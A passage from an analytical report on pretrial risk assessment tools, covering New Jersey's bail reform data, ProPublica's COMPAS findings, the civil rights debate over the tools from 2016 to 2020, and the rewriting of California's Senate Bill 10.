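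To score a defendant within a day or two, staff needed police to take fingerprints electronically so they could retrieve the person's criminal record. Fewer than a quarter of police departments did so in September 2016, but 94 percent did by January 2018. The courts also created a pretrial services agency and hired more than 250 people for it.

Persuading judges took longer. More than 400 of them were used to setting bail, and one who had handled criminal cases for about twenty years complained at a 2015 training session, "I don't need anyone to tell me how to set bail." The courts, the attorney general and the public defender held well over 100 sessions for judges, lawyers, local officials and community groups. During 2016 the courts also asked every judge to review the cases of people still in jail with bail set, especially when the amount was small.

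The law's effect is harder to assess because the jails began to empty before it came into force. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*, the pretrial jail population fell from 9,235 at the end of 2015 to 7,271 at the end of 2016 and 4,997 in June 2019. About 46 percent of the decline came before 2017, while some counties were only piloting parts of the reform.

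The population has since risen again, to 6,661 in June 2025. That is 28 percent below the level at the end of 2015 but only 9 percent below the level on the day the law took effect. About three-quarters of the reduction that remained in 2025 therefore came during the preparation year. Judges might not have reviewed those cases if the law had not been coming, so the early drop can still be credited to the reform as a whole, but not to the daily use of a score.

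### What changed after January 2017

Judges almost stopped ordering money bail. In 2017 they ordered it for 44 of the more than 44,000 defendants whom police had charged by warrant, the procedure that sends a person to jail to await a first hearing. In 2018 they released about 79 percent of such defendants, most with conditions, and detained about 20 percent.

The most detailed outside study is *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, from the nonprofit research organization MDRC. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) used records of 1.78 million arrests. They projected the trends from January 2009 to June 2016 into 2017 and counted the difference between the projected and actual figures as the effect of the reform. They left out the second half of 2016 because training and pilot projects had begun to change behavior. Arnold Ventures, which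 sponsored the PSA, paid for the study.

In July 2017 police made 12.5 percent fewer arrests than the trend predicted, almost entirely because they made fewer for minor offenses. To keep that change from distorting the court results, Anderson and colleagues looked only at indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies, where the number of arrests had stayed steady. Among these defendants, 7 percent were in jail after the detention hearing, compared with a predicted 22 percent, but the prediction describes an earlier type of hearing because detention hearings didn't exist before 2017. Time in jail is a safer measure, and 8.5 percent of defendants spent at least 30 days there, about a third below the predicted 13.1 percent.

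Part of the effect was short-lived. By the end of 2017, people facing indictable charges were about as likely to spend three or more days in jail as they would have been if the old trend had continued. In May of that year, the attorney general had lowered the score at which police guidelines supported seeking a warrant from 4 to 3, and the courts had added some gun charges to the list that triggered an automatic recommendation against release. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these changes were a likely cause. The formula had stayed the same, so their explanation is consistent with the evidence from Kentucky that the advice attached to a score can matter more than the score.

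The table below uses the judiciary's own figures on what happened after release. The 2014 and 2017 columns come from the comparison Rabner presents. The 2023 column comes from the New Jersey Judiciary's annual report for 2022 to 2024, released in January 2026, as Lowrey reported in *NJ Courts Report Bail Reform Successes, COVID Snags* (2026).

| Defendants released before trial | 2014 | 2017 | 2023 |
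|---|---|---|---|
| New indictable charge | 12.7% | 13.7% | 17.6% |
| New minor ("disorderly persons") charge | 11.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| Court appearance rate | 92.7% | 89.4% | over 90% |
| Cases finished by the end of follow-up | 80.4% | 78.2% | 46.9% |

The changes between 2014 and 2017 were small, and the courts' experts warned against reading much into them because the older data were hard to reconstruct. The rise by 2023 is larger, but the last row may explain some of it. The pandemic stopped jury trials and judgeships went unfilled, so defendants waited longer for trial and had more time to be rearrested. New expungement laws also removed many low-level cases from the records. The people in those cases tended to be at lower risk, so the rearrest rate looks higher without them.

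These figures don't show whether the state as a whole became more dangerous. *Evaluating Firearm Violence After New Jersey’s Cash Bail Reform* (Jahn, Simes and Jay, 2024) addressed that question by comparing New Jersey's gun deaths and shootings through 2019 with those of a synthetic control, a weighted mix drawn from 36 states without comparable reforms and built to match New Jersey's pre-reform record. Neither gun deaths nor shootings changed significantly in the overall population after the law took effect, and gun deaths did not change significantly among Black, white or Hispanic residents. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. For one quarter, the range ran from 0.71 fewer gun deaths per 100,000 people to 0.46 more, against a pre-reform average of 1.3. Still, the study does not support the prediction that releasing thousands of people would bring a wave of shootings.

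### Why nobody can isolate the score's effect

The PSA, the detention power, the limits on money bail, the monitoring program and the trial deadlines all took effect statewide on the same day in January 2017, though some counties had piloted parts of the reform about six months earlier. Anderson and colleagues could therefore compare the state with its own past but could not tell how much each part contributed to the effect. The Dane County trial, which varied only the score, found a negligible effect.

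New Jersey police could run a preliminary PSA when deciding between a warrant and a summons, which lets the person go with a court date. Judges saw a reviewed version at the first hearing. The warrant procedure became slower and more formal at the same time, so an officer who chose a summons in 2017 may have been responding to a low score or avoiding the paperwork.

The outcome of the first hearing matched the recommendation in 63 percent of cases with indictable charges, was stricter in 24 percent and was more lenient in 13 percent. Most of the mismatches arose because prosecutors asked for detention against the recommendation, or declined to ask when the recommendation was no release. The matches don't show that the recommendations changed decisions either, because a judge who agreed with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

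Prosecutors still differ widely in how often they seek detention. In the first half of 2025, they sought it for 80 percent of people charged by warrant in Atlantic County and 22 percent in Passaic County, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. Some of the gap probably comes from the police, who charged a smaller share of defendants by warrant in Atlantic, so the warrant cases there may have been more serious. But both counties use the same formula and grid, so the score leaves much to local choice.

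The PSA does rank people by risk. In 2023, 10.9 percent of released defendants with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 66.2 percent of those with the highest. In written answers to legislators for the 2026–2027 budget, the New Jersey Judiciary defended the violence flag in the same way, reporting new violent charges for about 17 percent of flagged defendants and 8 percent of the others. But these figures don't show how many people would be in jail today if New Jersey had passed the same law without a score.

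### Racial shares and the ACLU's two positions

Between 2014 and 2017, the average time Black defendants spent in jail before trial fell by about 10 days, from 42.3 to 32.0, while the average for white defendants fell by about 5, from 22.7 to 17.5. Both declines were just under a quarter, so the racial makeup of the jails stayed the same, with Black people making up about 54 percent of inmates in both 2012 and 2018. Their share rose to 60 percent in 2021 and was 55.9 percent in October 2024, in a state whose population is about 15 percent Black.

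MDRC's study also found that, at an earlier stage of the process, Black defendants made up 47.9 percent of people charged by warrant in 2017, compared with the 42.9 percent predicted from the previous trend. The shift toward summonses may have helped other defendants more than Black defendants, although the study can't show whether the score, the charges or officers' choices were responsible. MDRC has since begun the *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study* because, it says, there is little rigorous evidence on whether such reforms improve racial equity.

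The national ACLU and its New Jersey affiliate drew different conclusions from this record. In July 2018 the national organization joined more than 100 groups in a statement against risk scores. Jeff Robinson, its deputy legal director, acknowledged that states like New Jersey had improved their release rates but argued that the scores still didn't give judges the individual information they needed, according to Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government. The groups wanted a prompt hearing, with lawyers on both sides, before a neutral judge.

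The New Jersey affiliate thought concerns about biased data were valid and was monitoring the tool's effects. It still praised the reforms and called the fall in pretrial detention "dramatic" (Jones, 2019, *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias*). Its senior supervising attorney, Alexander Shalom, also argued that the state was virtually as safe as before (Penton, 2019, *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*).

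The positions of the national ACLU and its New Jersey affiliate are closer than they look. New Jersey already gave people facing detention much of what the national groups were asking for, including a lawyer at the first hearing. Public defenders had agreed to represent people at that hearing before checking their income. The affiliate was judging the whole law, and the practical alternative in New Jersey was money bail, while the national ACLU was judging a type of tool that other states might adopt without those protections.

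### Why the coalition lasted

Rabner credits cooperation among the three branches of government, long preparation, responsible news coverage, and a centralized system in which the chief justice, attorney general and public defender can each issue statewide instructions. He led the project, so his list may favor competence over luck. It also leaves out the bargain, although the committee's insistence on a single package suggests that its members thought the bargain was essential.

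Preparation explains the smooth launch and the judges' cooperation. It also produced regular public data, which supporters could cite when critics predicted a crime wave. But good administration doesn't explain why the ACLU kept supporting a law that created a new power to jail people before trial. The group would probably have withdrawn its support if the law had given defendants few rights, however efficiently the system ran.

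Luck clearly helped the law survive. Crime in New Jersey was falling during the law's first two years, and Rabner concedes that the decline can't be credited to the reform. In July 2017 June Rodgers sued the Arnold Foundation after a man allegedly shot her son. A court had released the man following a PSA score. Such cases can destroy a bail reform, but Rabner thinks the press covered them without sensationalizing them. With worse crime figures or a more hostile press, politicians might have abandoned the law regardless of the rights it contained.

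The bundle of rights best explains why the defense side stayed in the coalition after national opinion turned. Public defenders and the state ACLU could object to the score and still have strong reasons to protect the rest of the law. Prosecutors also had a reason to stay, because the deal had let them seek pretrial detention. This explanation is an inference from one state, where a small circle of powerful officials may have made a deal easier to strike and enforce than it would be elsewhere.

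If the explanation is right, support should weaken when the state takes back part of the bargain. Rabner reconvened the committee in 2023 to address problems that had built up during the pandemic, and it issued 31 recommendations. Legislators included one of them in a bill introduced in January 2026. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the bill would let a recommendation of no release count as strong evidence against the presumption of release. That would give defendants less protection. The reaction of the defenders and the state ACLU would be a harder test of the coalition than 2019, when the jail population was close to its lowest.

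## How national civil rights and reform groups turned against the tools, 2016–2020

Public defenders and the state ACLU in New Jersey kept supporting a law that relied partly on a risk score while national support for the scores weakened. The national decline began with a news investigation in May 2016, and by February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute had renounced the tools after promoting them for years.

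### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that Broward County, Florida, used mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and searched court and jail records for new arrests. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4, which its maker called medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

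| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized mistaken scores. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. For high scores alone, the ratio was three to one. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected the accusation of bias. Its researchers argued that a fair score is equally reliable for each race, and ProPublica's figures in the last row roughly support them. Each side was right about its own measure, and a tool can't equalize both measures while rearrest rates differ by race.

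The reporters also found that among defendants of the same age and sex, with the same criminal history and outcome afterward, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to score medium or high. This comes closer to showing that the tool treated similar people differently. But the comparison left out defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which may explain some of the gap.

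The study was weak evidence against the PSA, the tool that most reformers were promoting. It followed people for two years after their assessment, whereas a bail decision concerns the months before trial, and it did not examine the COMPAS score for missing court. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA uses no questionnaire.

The investigation still changed minds. Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute said Vera "really started to sound the alarm" after it, according to The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. Vera's forerunner had built one of the first pretrial tools. *The Siren Song of Objectivity*, a later column on the tools in The Champion by the president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, opens with two young men from Broward County.

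ProPublica also reported how little research had tested the tools. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that, for most of them, only one or two U.S. studies had tested whether the predictions were valid, and the tool's developers had often done the testing themselves. Asked about studies of racial bias, Desmarais told the reporters, "The data do not exist." By then, Kentucky's risk assessment mandate had been in force for almost five years, and New Jersey's would take effect within months.

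### Defense lawyers say yes, Human Rights Watch says no

On May 10, 2017, a year after the investigation, five national associations of public defenders and defense lawyers, including the National Association for Public Defense, endorsed the tools. Their *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* called for validated tools "in all jurisdictions" as a "necessary component of a fair pretrial release system". The associations argued that concerns about bias should guide how courts used the tools but not deter courts from using them.

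The associations were mainly trying to end money bail, and they pointed to places that had released many people without it. Washington, DC, released 90 percent of arrested people without a financial bond, and New Jersey had reported a similar rate in the first months of its reform. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the share of Black youths released at the first screening had risen from 44 to 51 percent. Most of this evidence, like New Jersey's, can't isolate the effect of the score, because it was introduced along with other changes. For racial fairness, the associations relied on the Arnold Foundation's finding that Black and white defendants in the same risk category failed at nearly the same rate. This property is called calibration, and ProPublica had just shown that a roughly calibrated tool could still have very different error rates for Black and white defendants.

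Human Rights Watch rejected a set of draft principles for bail reform that accepted risk scores with safeguards. In a July 2017 letter to the leaders of the Katal Center and Civil Rights Corps, two other reform groups that had received the draft, Human Rights Watch (2017) argued that the tools should have no role in pretrial justice. Its senior researcher, John Raphling, objected to judging people by a profile of others like them. He also argued that officials can adjust a scoring system to jail more people as easily as fewer, and that New Jersey was already adjusting its own under pressure.

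New Jersey's stricter rules on gun charges that year showed that the warning was well founded. Raphling also predicted that judges would override advice to release people and follow advice to detain them. Evidence from Kentucky supports the first prediction but can't test the second, because the state's law gave judges no advice to detain anyone.

### The Shared Statement of July 2018

On July 30, 2018, more than 100 organizations published a shared statement of concerns about risk scores. The list of signers in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* now has 119 names, including the ACLU, the NAACP, Civil Rights Corps and about 20 community bail funds. Some public defenders' offices also signed, although their national associations still officially endorsed the tools.

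Technology groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society also signed. This was an early example of civil rights and digital rights groups taking a joint position on a predictive algorithm. The list of signers doesn't show whether the bail fight created ties between these groups or relied on existing ones.

The groups urged courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using risk scores. They then set six principles for places that kept using a tool anyway:

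1. Officials must design and use it in ways that reduce, and eventually eliminate, unwarranted racial disparities.
2. Local communities must have a say in its development and oversight, and independent data scientists must revalidate it regularly.
3. It must never recommend detention. In most cases it must recommend release on recognizance, and in the others a hearing.
4. A judge may order detention or supervision only after a prompt individual hearing, at which the prosecution proves a specific danger or risk of flight.
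5. It must report the chance that a person will succeed on release, not the chance of failure.
6. The public and the defense must be able to inspect how it works, and defense lawyers must be able to challenge a client's score.

The tools were already widespread, which helps explain why the statement opposed them and also set rules for their use. An NACDL article that June estimated that a quarter of Americans lived somewhere that used one. Hannah Sassaman of the Media Mobilizing Project, a Philadelphia group, said that if courts were going to bring scores into bail reform, "then we demand power over them". Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, wrote that opponents might still accept a package of reforms that included a score. Both worked at Upturn, a nonprofit that helped develop the statement. Their explanation fits the ACLU's New Jersey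 affiliate, which defended its state's law after the national ACLU had signed the statement.

Some of the groups' conditions were modest, and Reason's *As Bail Reforms Gain Steam, Civil Rights Groups Warn About Overreliance* noted that New Jersey's detention hearings already provided similar protections. Other conditions came close to a ban. In a longer commentary, the groups wanted courts to withdraw any tool that did not by itself reduce detention, as confirmed by an independent audit. Even New Jersey could not have met that test, because its risk score took effect at the same time as the rest of its bail reform law. The groups also left the hardest question about racial fairness, which measure or combination of measures to use, to each jurisdiction.

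The signers offered some evidence that the labels were misleading. In the press release, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund reported that New York City's tool had rated 88 percent of the fund's clients a moderate or high risk of flight and had not recommended their release. Yet 95 percent made every court date. These figures can't measure the tool's accuracy, because the clients weren't a random sample and had the fund's help, but they do show that many people not recommended for release could return to court with modest support.

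The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had developed the PSA, replied the next day. It agreed that tools should be transparent, independently validated and designed to reduce racial disparity, with community input. It objected to the suggestion that officials could hand responsibility for detention decisions to a score, because judges could choose whether to consider one. But this meant judges could also ignore the score and keep jailing people, as Kentucky's judges had shown, so the foundation's answer made the tool look less useful as well as less dangerous.

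### From conditional support to rejection

By March 2019, the defenders' associations no longer wanted scores used everywhere. In their *Joint Statement* (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA, 2019), they supported a validated tool only where local defense lawyers and affected communities had shown that it would reduce unnecessary detention and help eliminate racial bias. They added that courts should never use a score to justify detention.

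The associations had not turned against the tools outright, and a footnote credited the scores with helping some places replace money bail. In 2017 the associations treated a score as necessary and bias as something to monitor. By 2019 they said a jurisdiction had to show beforehand that a score would help, and they had dropped their 2017 list of success stories. This position is hard to reconcile with a statewide mandate, because defenders in one county might want the score while those in the next might not.

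Academic critics took a harder line that summer. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) told court officials that the problems "cannot be resolved". Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, both known for their research on bias in AI systems, were among those who signed the version sent to an Illinois court commission.

Barabas and colleagues' strongest point concerned violence. In the data used to build the PSA, 92 percent of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime, so a tool designed only to be right as often as possible would predict that nobody would be violent. But flagged people were still about four times as likely as the others to be arrested for violence, 8 percent against 2 percent. Barabas and colleagues went too far in claiming that no tool could distinguish one person's risk of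 violence from another's. They relied on research suggesting that the plausible range for an individual's risk is very wide, but a tool can still separate groups with different average risks.

In January 2020, opponents of the tools won in Ohio. A state task force had recommended giving every judge a validated risk tool, but the state's supreme court justices voted 5 to 2 to remove that recommendation from the proposals they sent to the legislature. The Appeal reported that the ACLU of Ohio had persuaded them. Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor, who voted to keep the recommendation, said the tools were "no substitute for the discretion of the judge" and that judges would go on using them.

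Three weeks later, on February 7, the Pretrial Justice Institute reversed its position. This hurt supporters more than any critic's statement had, because the institute had been a leading ally. It had helped spread the scores to most states, and New Jersey had adopted its tool partly at the institute's urging, according to *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020). The institute had also published a paper titled *Pretrial Risk Assessment Can Produce Race-Neutral Results*.

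In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), the institute said that about three years earlier it had heard objections from civil rights groups, researchers and people who had been through the system, but had been too focused on fighting money bail to listen. "We made a mistake," its staff wrote, and "we did not have the right people at the table". The institute had already opposed using scores to decide on detention, and now it also opposed using them to set release conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring.

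The institute did mention results, noting that some places had released many more people, that many had not, and that racial disparities persisted in both. But Meghan Guevara, one of its leaders, told The Appeal that the data behind the tools was inherently biased and that "there is no way around that". *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), a longer argument the institute published in November, put racial equity first among its reasons and the research on accuracy second. Better predictions or another validation study would not have kept the institute on the reformers' side, but earlier consultation might have, although an organization explaining why it changed its mind may overstate how much it learned from listening.

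### The case against the tools

Robinson and Koepke set out the civil rights case in December 2019, two months before the institute's reversal. One of their main objections was to the arrest data. They quote Sandra Mayson, a law professor who had been a public defender in New Orleans. Police there often arrested Black men for trivial things and seldom arrested white men, so three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man but strong evidence about a white man. A formula that ignores race gives both men the same score. Giving arrests less weight for Black defendants would require using race as an input, which the PSA was designed to avoid. New York City was then rebuilding its tool on records from 2009 to 2015, a period that included police practices a court had ruled unconstitutional.

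They also argue that the tools predict the wrong things. A judge needs to know whether someone will flee or hurt somebody, but the tools mostly predict missed court dates and new arrests of any kind. People often miss court because of a late bus, a shift at work or a lack of child care. The Pretrial Justice Institute cited data showing that only 3 percent of people released on felony charges never appeared and were still missing after a year. A score for "failure to appear" doesn't distinguish someone who forgets a date and needs a reminder from someone who plans to leave the state and may need supervision.

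Somebody also has to decide which probabilities count as "high risk" and what to recommend for each label. They often do this in private, and Robinson and Koepke argue that it is a political decision presented as a technical one. They report that 83.5 percent of people in the highest-risk group succeeded on release under the federal courts' tool, 74 percent under the PSA and 57.9 percent under COMPAS. Calling someone with a 74 percent chance of success "high risk" could easily mislead a judge. In one study, people guessed that those with such labels reoffended at more than twice the true rate, although that study concerned decisions about sexually violent offenders rather than bail.

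The PSA figure comes from Kentucky and counts only new arrests. In the Pretrial Justice Institute's table for the same state, 26.3 percent of the group rated at highest risk of a new arrest were arrested, and 32.1 percent of the group rated at highest risk of missing court failed to appear. Results elsewhere were worse. An APPR training table in the Utah Judicial Council's *Standing Committee on Pretrial Release and Supervision Meeting Agenda* (2021) gives the top group only a 47 percent chance of staying free of arrest. In New Jersey in 2023, about two-thirds of the top group faced a new charge. The claim that most "high-risk" people succeed was therefore true in Kentucky but not everywhere. The argument is stronger for violence, since fewer than 13 percent of those the PSA or COMPAS rated most dangerous were arrested for a new violent crime.

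Civil rights groups' last major objection was a fear that reformers would spend their money and political support on installing scores instead of winning larger changes. The changes Robinson and Koepke describe are automatic release for broad categories of charges, detention only for a short list of serious ones, full hearings with lawyers, and help with transport and child care. Nobody has measured whether scores crowd out such reforms. The Pretrial Justice Institute's account of its own work supports the fear, since it admitted it had "doubled down" on scores and ending money bonds. But New Jersey adopted its score alongside broader changes, which shows that a jurisdiction can do both.

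### The case for the tools

The fullest reply was an open letter to the Pretrial Justice Institute from three researchers, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who then published a revised version as *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021). The evidence had changed considerably since 2016, when Desmarais, the lead author, told ProPublica that no data on racial bias existed. The paper cites many studies from 2019 and later, so some of its evidence became available only after Kentucky and New Jersey had imposed their mandates.

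Defenders of the tools mainly argue that they improve on a judge's unaided judgment. A judge at a first hearing often has a few minutes to read a file and will assess risk with or without a formula. Under state laws and bail schedules, judges are already supposed to consider the charge and the person's record. Arrest records contain racial bias, but judges read the same records and may add biases of their own. If a formula is published, anyone can see how much each fact counts, and its designers can change the weights. Decades of research also show that statistical predictions tend to be more accurate than unaided human judgment.

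On race, Desmarais and colleagues point out that critics relied heavily on ProPublica's study of one tool in one county. Studies of other tools did not consistently find the same pattern, and some found that the scores predicted better for people of color than for white people. They also argue, reasonably, that unequal errors are not enough to show that a tool makes racial disparities worse. Researchers have to compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, which few critics had done.

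But supporters have to meet the same standard when they claim that scores improve decisions. Desmarais and colleagues write that release rates rise when judges actually use the results. That isn't strong evidence for a mandate, because judges who choose to follow a score may already be more willing to release people. The Dane County trial did compare decisions made with and without a score and found no gain in judges' accuracy.

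The authors also had professional ties to the tools. James Austin's organization, the JFA Institute, had validated Kentucky's original checklist, and several endorsers of the letter had studied or tested risk scores for years. This work gave them expertise and a stake in the outcome. The authors acknowledged that many other researchers had commented on the letter but declined to endorse it.

The two camps agreed on more than their headlines suggest. Desmarais and colleagues supported a presumption of release, a narrow set of cases eligible for detention, and defendants' right to see and contest their scores. Arnold Ventures, formerly the Arnold Foundation, endorsed the Partnership on AI's recommendations for risk tools in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), but still defended validated tools as a better basis for decisions than bail schedules.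 By then it also accepted that courts should not base detention on scores.

By June 2021 APPR was training courts to remove detention from their grids, to avoid alarming colors such as red, and to stop raising a person's level automatically because of the charge. Its example described people as likely to appear or stay arrest-free, which is close to the Shared Statement's fifth principle. But many courts already used the tools routinely to decide on detention, and a promoter's later advice does little to change an established practice. In a 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, 73 percent of counties with a tool said they used it to decide whether to release or detain people.

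The disagreement has continued. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) cites Desmarais's article in its defense of the tools, *Pretrial Assessments* (2024). The Bail Project, a nonprofit that pays bail for people across the country, still opposes them, arguing in *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)* that the tools group together people with very different circumstances.

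### Disputes over facts and disputes over values

In 2020, the evidence on whether risk scores reduce jailing was thin. Desmarais and colleagues cite a 2019 review led by Jodi Viljoen as part of the research showing lower detention with the tools. Robinson and Koepke quote the same review's conclusion that "the overall strength of evidence that tools reduce placements is low". Viljoen endorsed the letter defending the tools. Both camps could cite the review because it found some reductions but only weak evidence for them.

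How the tools affect racial gaps is also a factual question. Critics had one result, from a 2018 paper by Bo Cowgill that compared defendants just above and below the cutoffs in COMPAS. Scoring just above the violence cutoff added about two months in jail for Black defendants and had no statistically clear effect for white defendants. This suggests that the label itself can lead to unequal treatment. It doesn't show whether the racial gap would have been smaller without the tool, because everyone in the comparison had a score.

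The argument over arrest data is partly about how far arrests reflect policing instead of behavior, which researchers can estimate and which probably differs between drug possession and robbery. It is also about how much a court should hold a biased record against someone, a question of values that research can't settle. O'Connor treated a longer list of convictions as a fact that a judge should weigh, while the Pretrial Justice Institute treated it as a product of structural racism. Mayson, whose New Orleans example helped the critics, endorsed the open letter defending the tools. She could accept that the data were biased and still think a judge would do worse without a score.

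Other disputes are mainly about values. People who accept every number in ProPublica's table can disagree about whether equal reliability or equal error rates matters more, how much danger justifies jail, and whether a court should ever restrict one person's freedom because of what similar people did. In a 2018 Pew survey, two-thirds or more of respondents who saw the actual success rates supported releasing people whom the tools often label moderate or high risk. That suggests many courts set their labels more cautiously than the public would, but it doesn't settle what courts owe a defendant.

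Much of the conflict arose because supporters and critics compared the tools with different alternatives. Supporters had in mind a hurried judge and a bail schedule, while critics had in mind automatic release for most people and a full hearing for the rest. The critics' system might well be fairer, but it needs a legislature willing to pass it. In November 2020, Californians voting on Proposition 25 could choose a system built on risk scores or keep money bail, but they could not choose the system the critics preferred.

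## California: Senate Bill 10 and the defeat of Proposition 25

Many of the groups that opposed Proposition 25 had helped create Senate Bill 10, the law it put to a vote. In early 2017 the bill had nine sponsoring organizations, including the ACLU of California, the state's public defenders' association and SEIU California, a large service workers' union. By the time Governor Jerry Brown signed it on August 28, 2018, the ACLU opposed it, and the state's judges, who had objected to the sponsors' version, had asked him to sign. The bail industry then gathered enough signatures to suspend the law until a public vote, and Californians repealed it before it took effect.

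### The sponsors' bill and the judges' bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2016), as Senator Bob Hertzberg introduced it in December 2016, only declared an intent to reduce pretrial jailing and to stop holding people because they couldn't afford bail. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Bail* (2017) describes the first detailed version, from March 2017. It would have required every county to set up a pretrial agency to score most people booked into jail, and a judge who departed from the agency's advice would have had to give reasons.

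The sponsors of Senate Bill 10 accepted a risk assessment mandate before judges reshaped the bill, in the same spring that the national defenders' associations endorsed the tools. Later accounts tend to miss this. *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* (White, 2020) contrasts an original bill that created pretrial agencies with a final one that required a scoring tool. *A strange bedfellows alliance on bail*, by Dan Walters in CalMatters, says legislators inserted risk assessment at the behest of judges.

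The sponsors had paired the score with limits on detention and money bail. A judge could hold someone until trial only on one of three grounds taken from the state constitution, and could not consider the score in that decision. Money bail remained, but only in amounts the person could afford. This was close to the bargain in New Jersey, where defenders accepted a score as one part of a law that protected their clients in other ways.

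Judges wanted more freedom to detain defendants. The Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, objected in its letter *Senate Bill 10 (Hertzberg), as amended March 27, 2017* (2017) that the bill tied detention to the charge instead of the person's risk, so a judge might have to release someone with a high risk score and a violent record. The council also thought the bill would discourage judges from departing from an agency's recommendation, and it asked for at least two years to prepare. In October 2017, a working group set up by the chief justice recommended replacing money bail with a risk-based system and using preventive detention more widely.

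LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2018) lists no new version of the bill between September 2017 and August 2018. On August 16, 2018, Hertzberg presented a rewrite, and the Judicial Council of California endorsed it the same day, noting that it incorporated the working group's ten recommendations. The table compares the sponsors' version with the law Brown signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018).

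| | March 2017 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | Allowed, in affordable amounts | Abolished |
| Most misdemeanor arrests | Release by the pretrial agency | Release within 12 hours, with more exceptions |
| Grounds for holding someone until trial | Three, from the state constitution | Wider, including a general finding that no conditions would be enough |
| Score at the detention hearing | Judge could not consider it | Judge could consider it |
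| Publication | Counties had to publish the tool's factors, weights and validation data | No such duty |

The rewritten bill did more than the sponsors' version to end money bail, the reformers' original target. In exchange, it removed most of that version's limits on jailing people before trial.

The ACLU of California withdrew as a sponsor that day and declared itself neutral. It praised the end of commercial bail but wanted data that outsiders could check for racial bias, independent pretrial agencies and stronger due process. Four days later it opposed the bill, objecting to "an overly broad presumption of preventative detention" in a statement that did not mention risk scores. Other opponents made the scores their main objection. *JustLeadershipUSA Denounces The Signing Into Law Of Incarceration Expansion Bill SB10* (Steppling, 2018) attacked the law for replacing money bail with "racially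 biased risk assessment technology" in all 58 counties.

Another sponsor, the community group Silicon Valley De-Bug, protested outside the Capitol. Its director, Raj Jayadev, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that grassroots groups had "pushed the boulder up the hill" before the rewrite. California Attorneys for Criminal Justice, an early supporter, also came out against the bill. SEIU and the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, a group led by formerly incarcerated people, kept supporting the bill, as did some outside supporters, including Disability Rights California (*SB 10 (HERTZBERG) as amended August 20, 2018*, 2018).

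The Assembly passed the bill on August 20 by 41 to 27, in the count reported that evening, and the Senate then passed it 26 to 12. By contrast, Kentucky's legislature had passed its mandate almost unanimously. Senator Nancy Skinner, who supported Senate Bill 10, acknowledged concerns that judicial bias could affect the new process and promised, "We will fix that," according to Governing.

### Two arrests under the law

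If police arrested someone for shoplifting, a misdemeanor, and the person had no open cases or recent trouble with the courts, the final law required the jail to release them within 12 hours of booking, without bail or a risk score. This was the law's most generous provision and the one least dependent on an algorithm. The Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research group, estimated that it would have sent home within 12 hours about 142,500 people a year who were being held for around two days or longer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020).

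The list of exceptions was long, however, and covered domestic violence, stalking, three or more warrants for missed court dates in the past year, and any pending criminal case. The hypothetical 30-year-old in the earlier PSA example has a pending charge, so a shoplifting arrest would lead to a risk assessment. Even with a low score, the assessment staff could not release this person. A judge could do so in an early review, unless the pending case was a felony, but the law did not require courts to offer that review. Unless a judge released them, the person would wait in jail until arraignment, the first formal hearing on the charge.

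Now suppose police arrest a different person, with no pending case, for stealing a car, a felony that involves no violence. Staff would run the tool and collect the person's record, normally within 24 hours and at most within 36. What happened next depended on the result:

- With a low score, staff had to release the person without asking a judge.
- With a medium score, staff would follow a rule written by the local court, which could exclude more offenses but could not exclude everyone in the medium group.
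- With a high score, the person stayed in jail until arraignment, and neither staff nor a judge could release them sooner.

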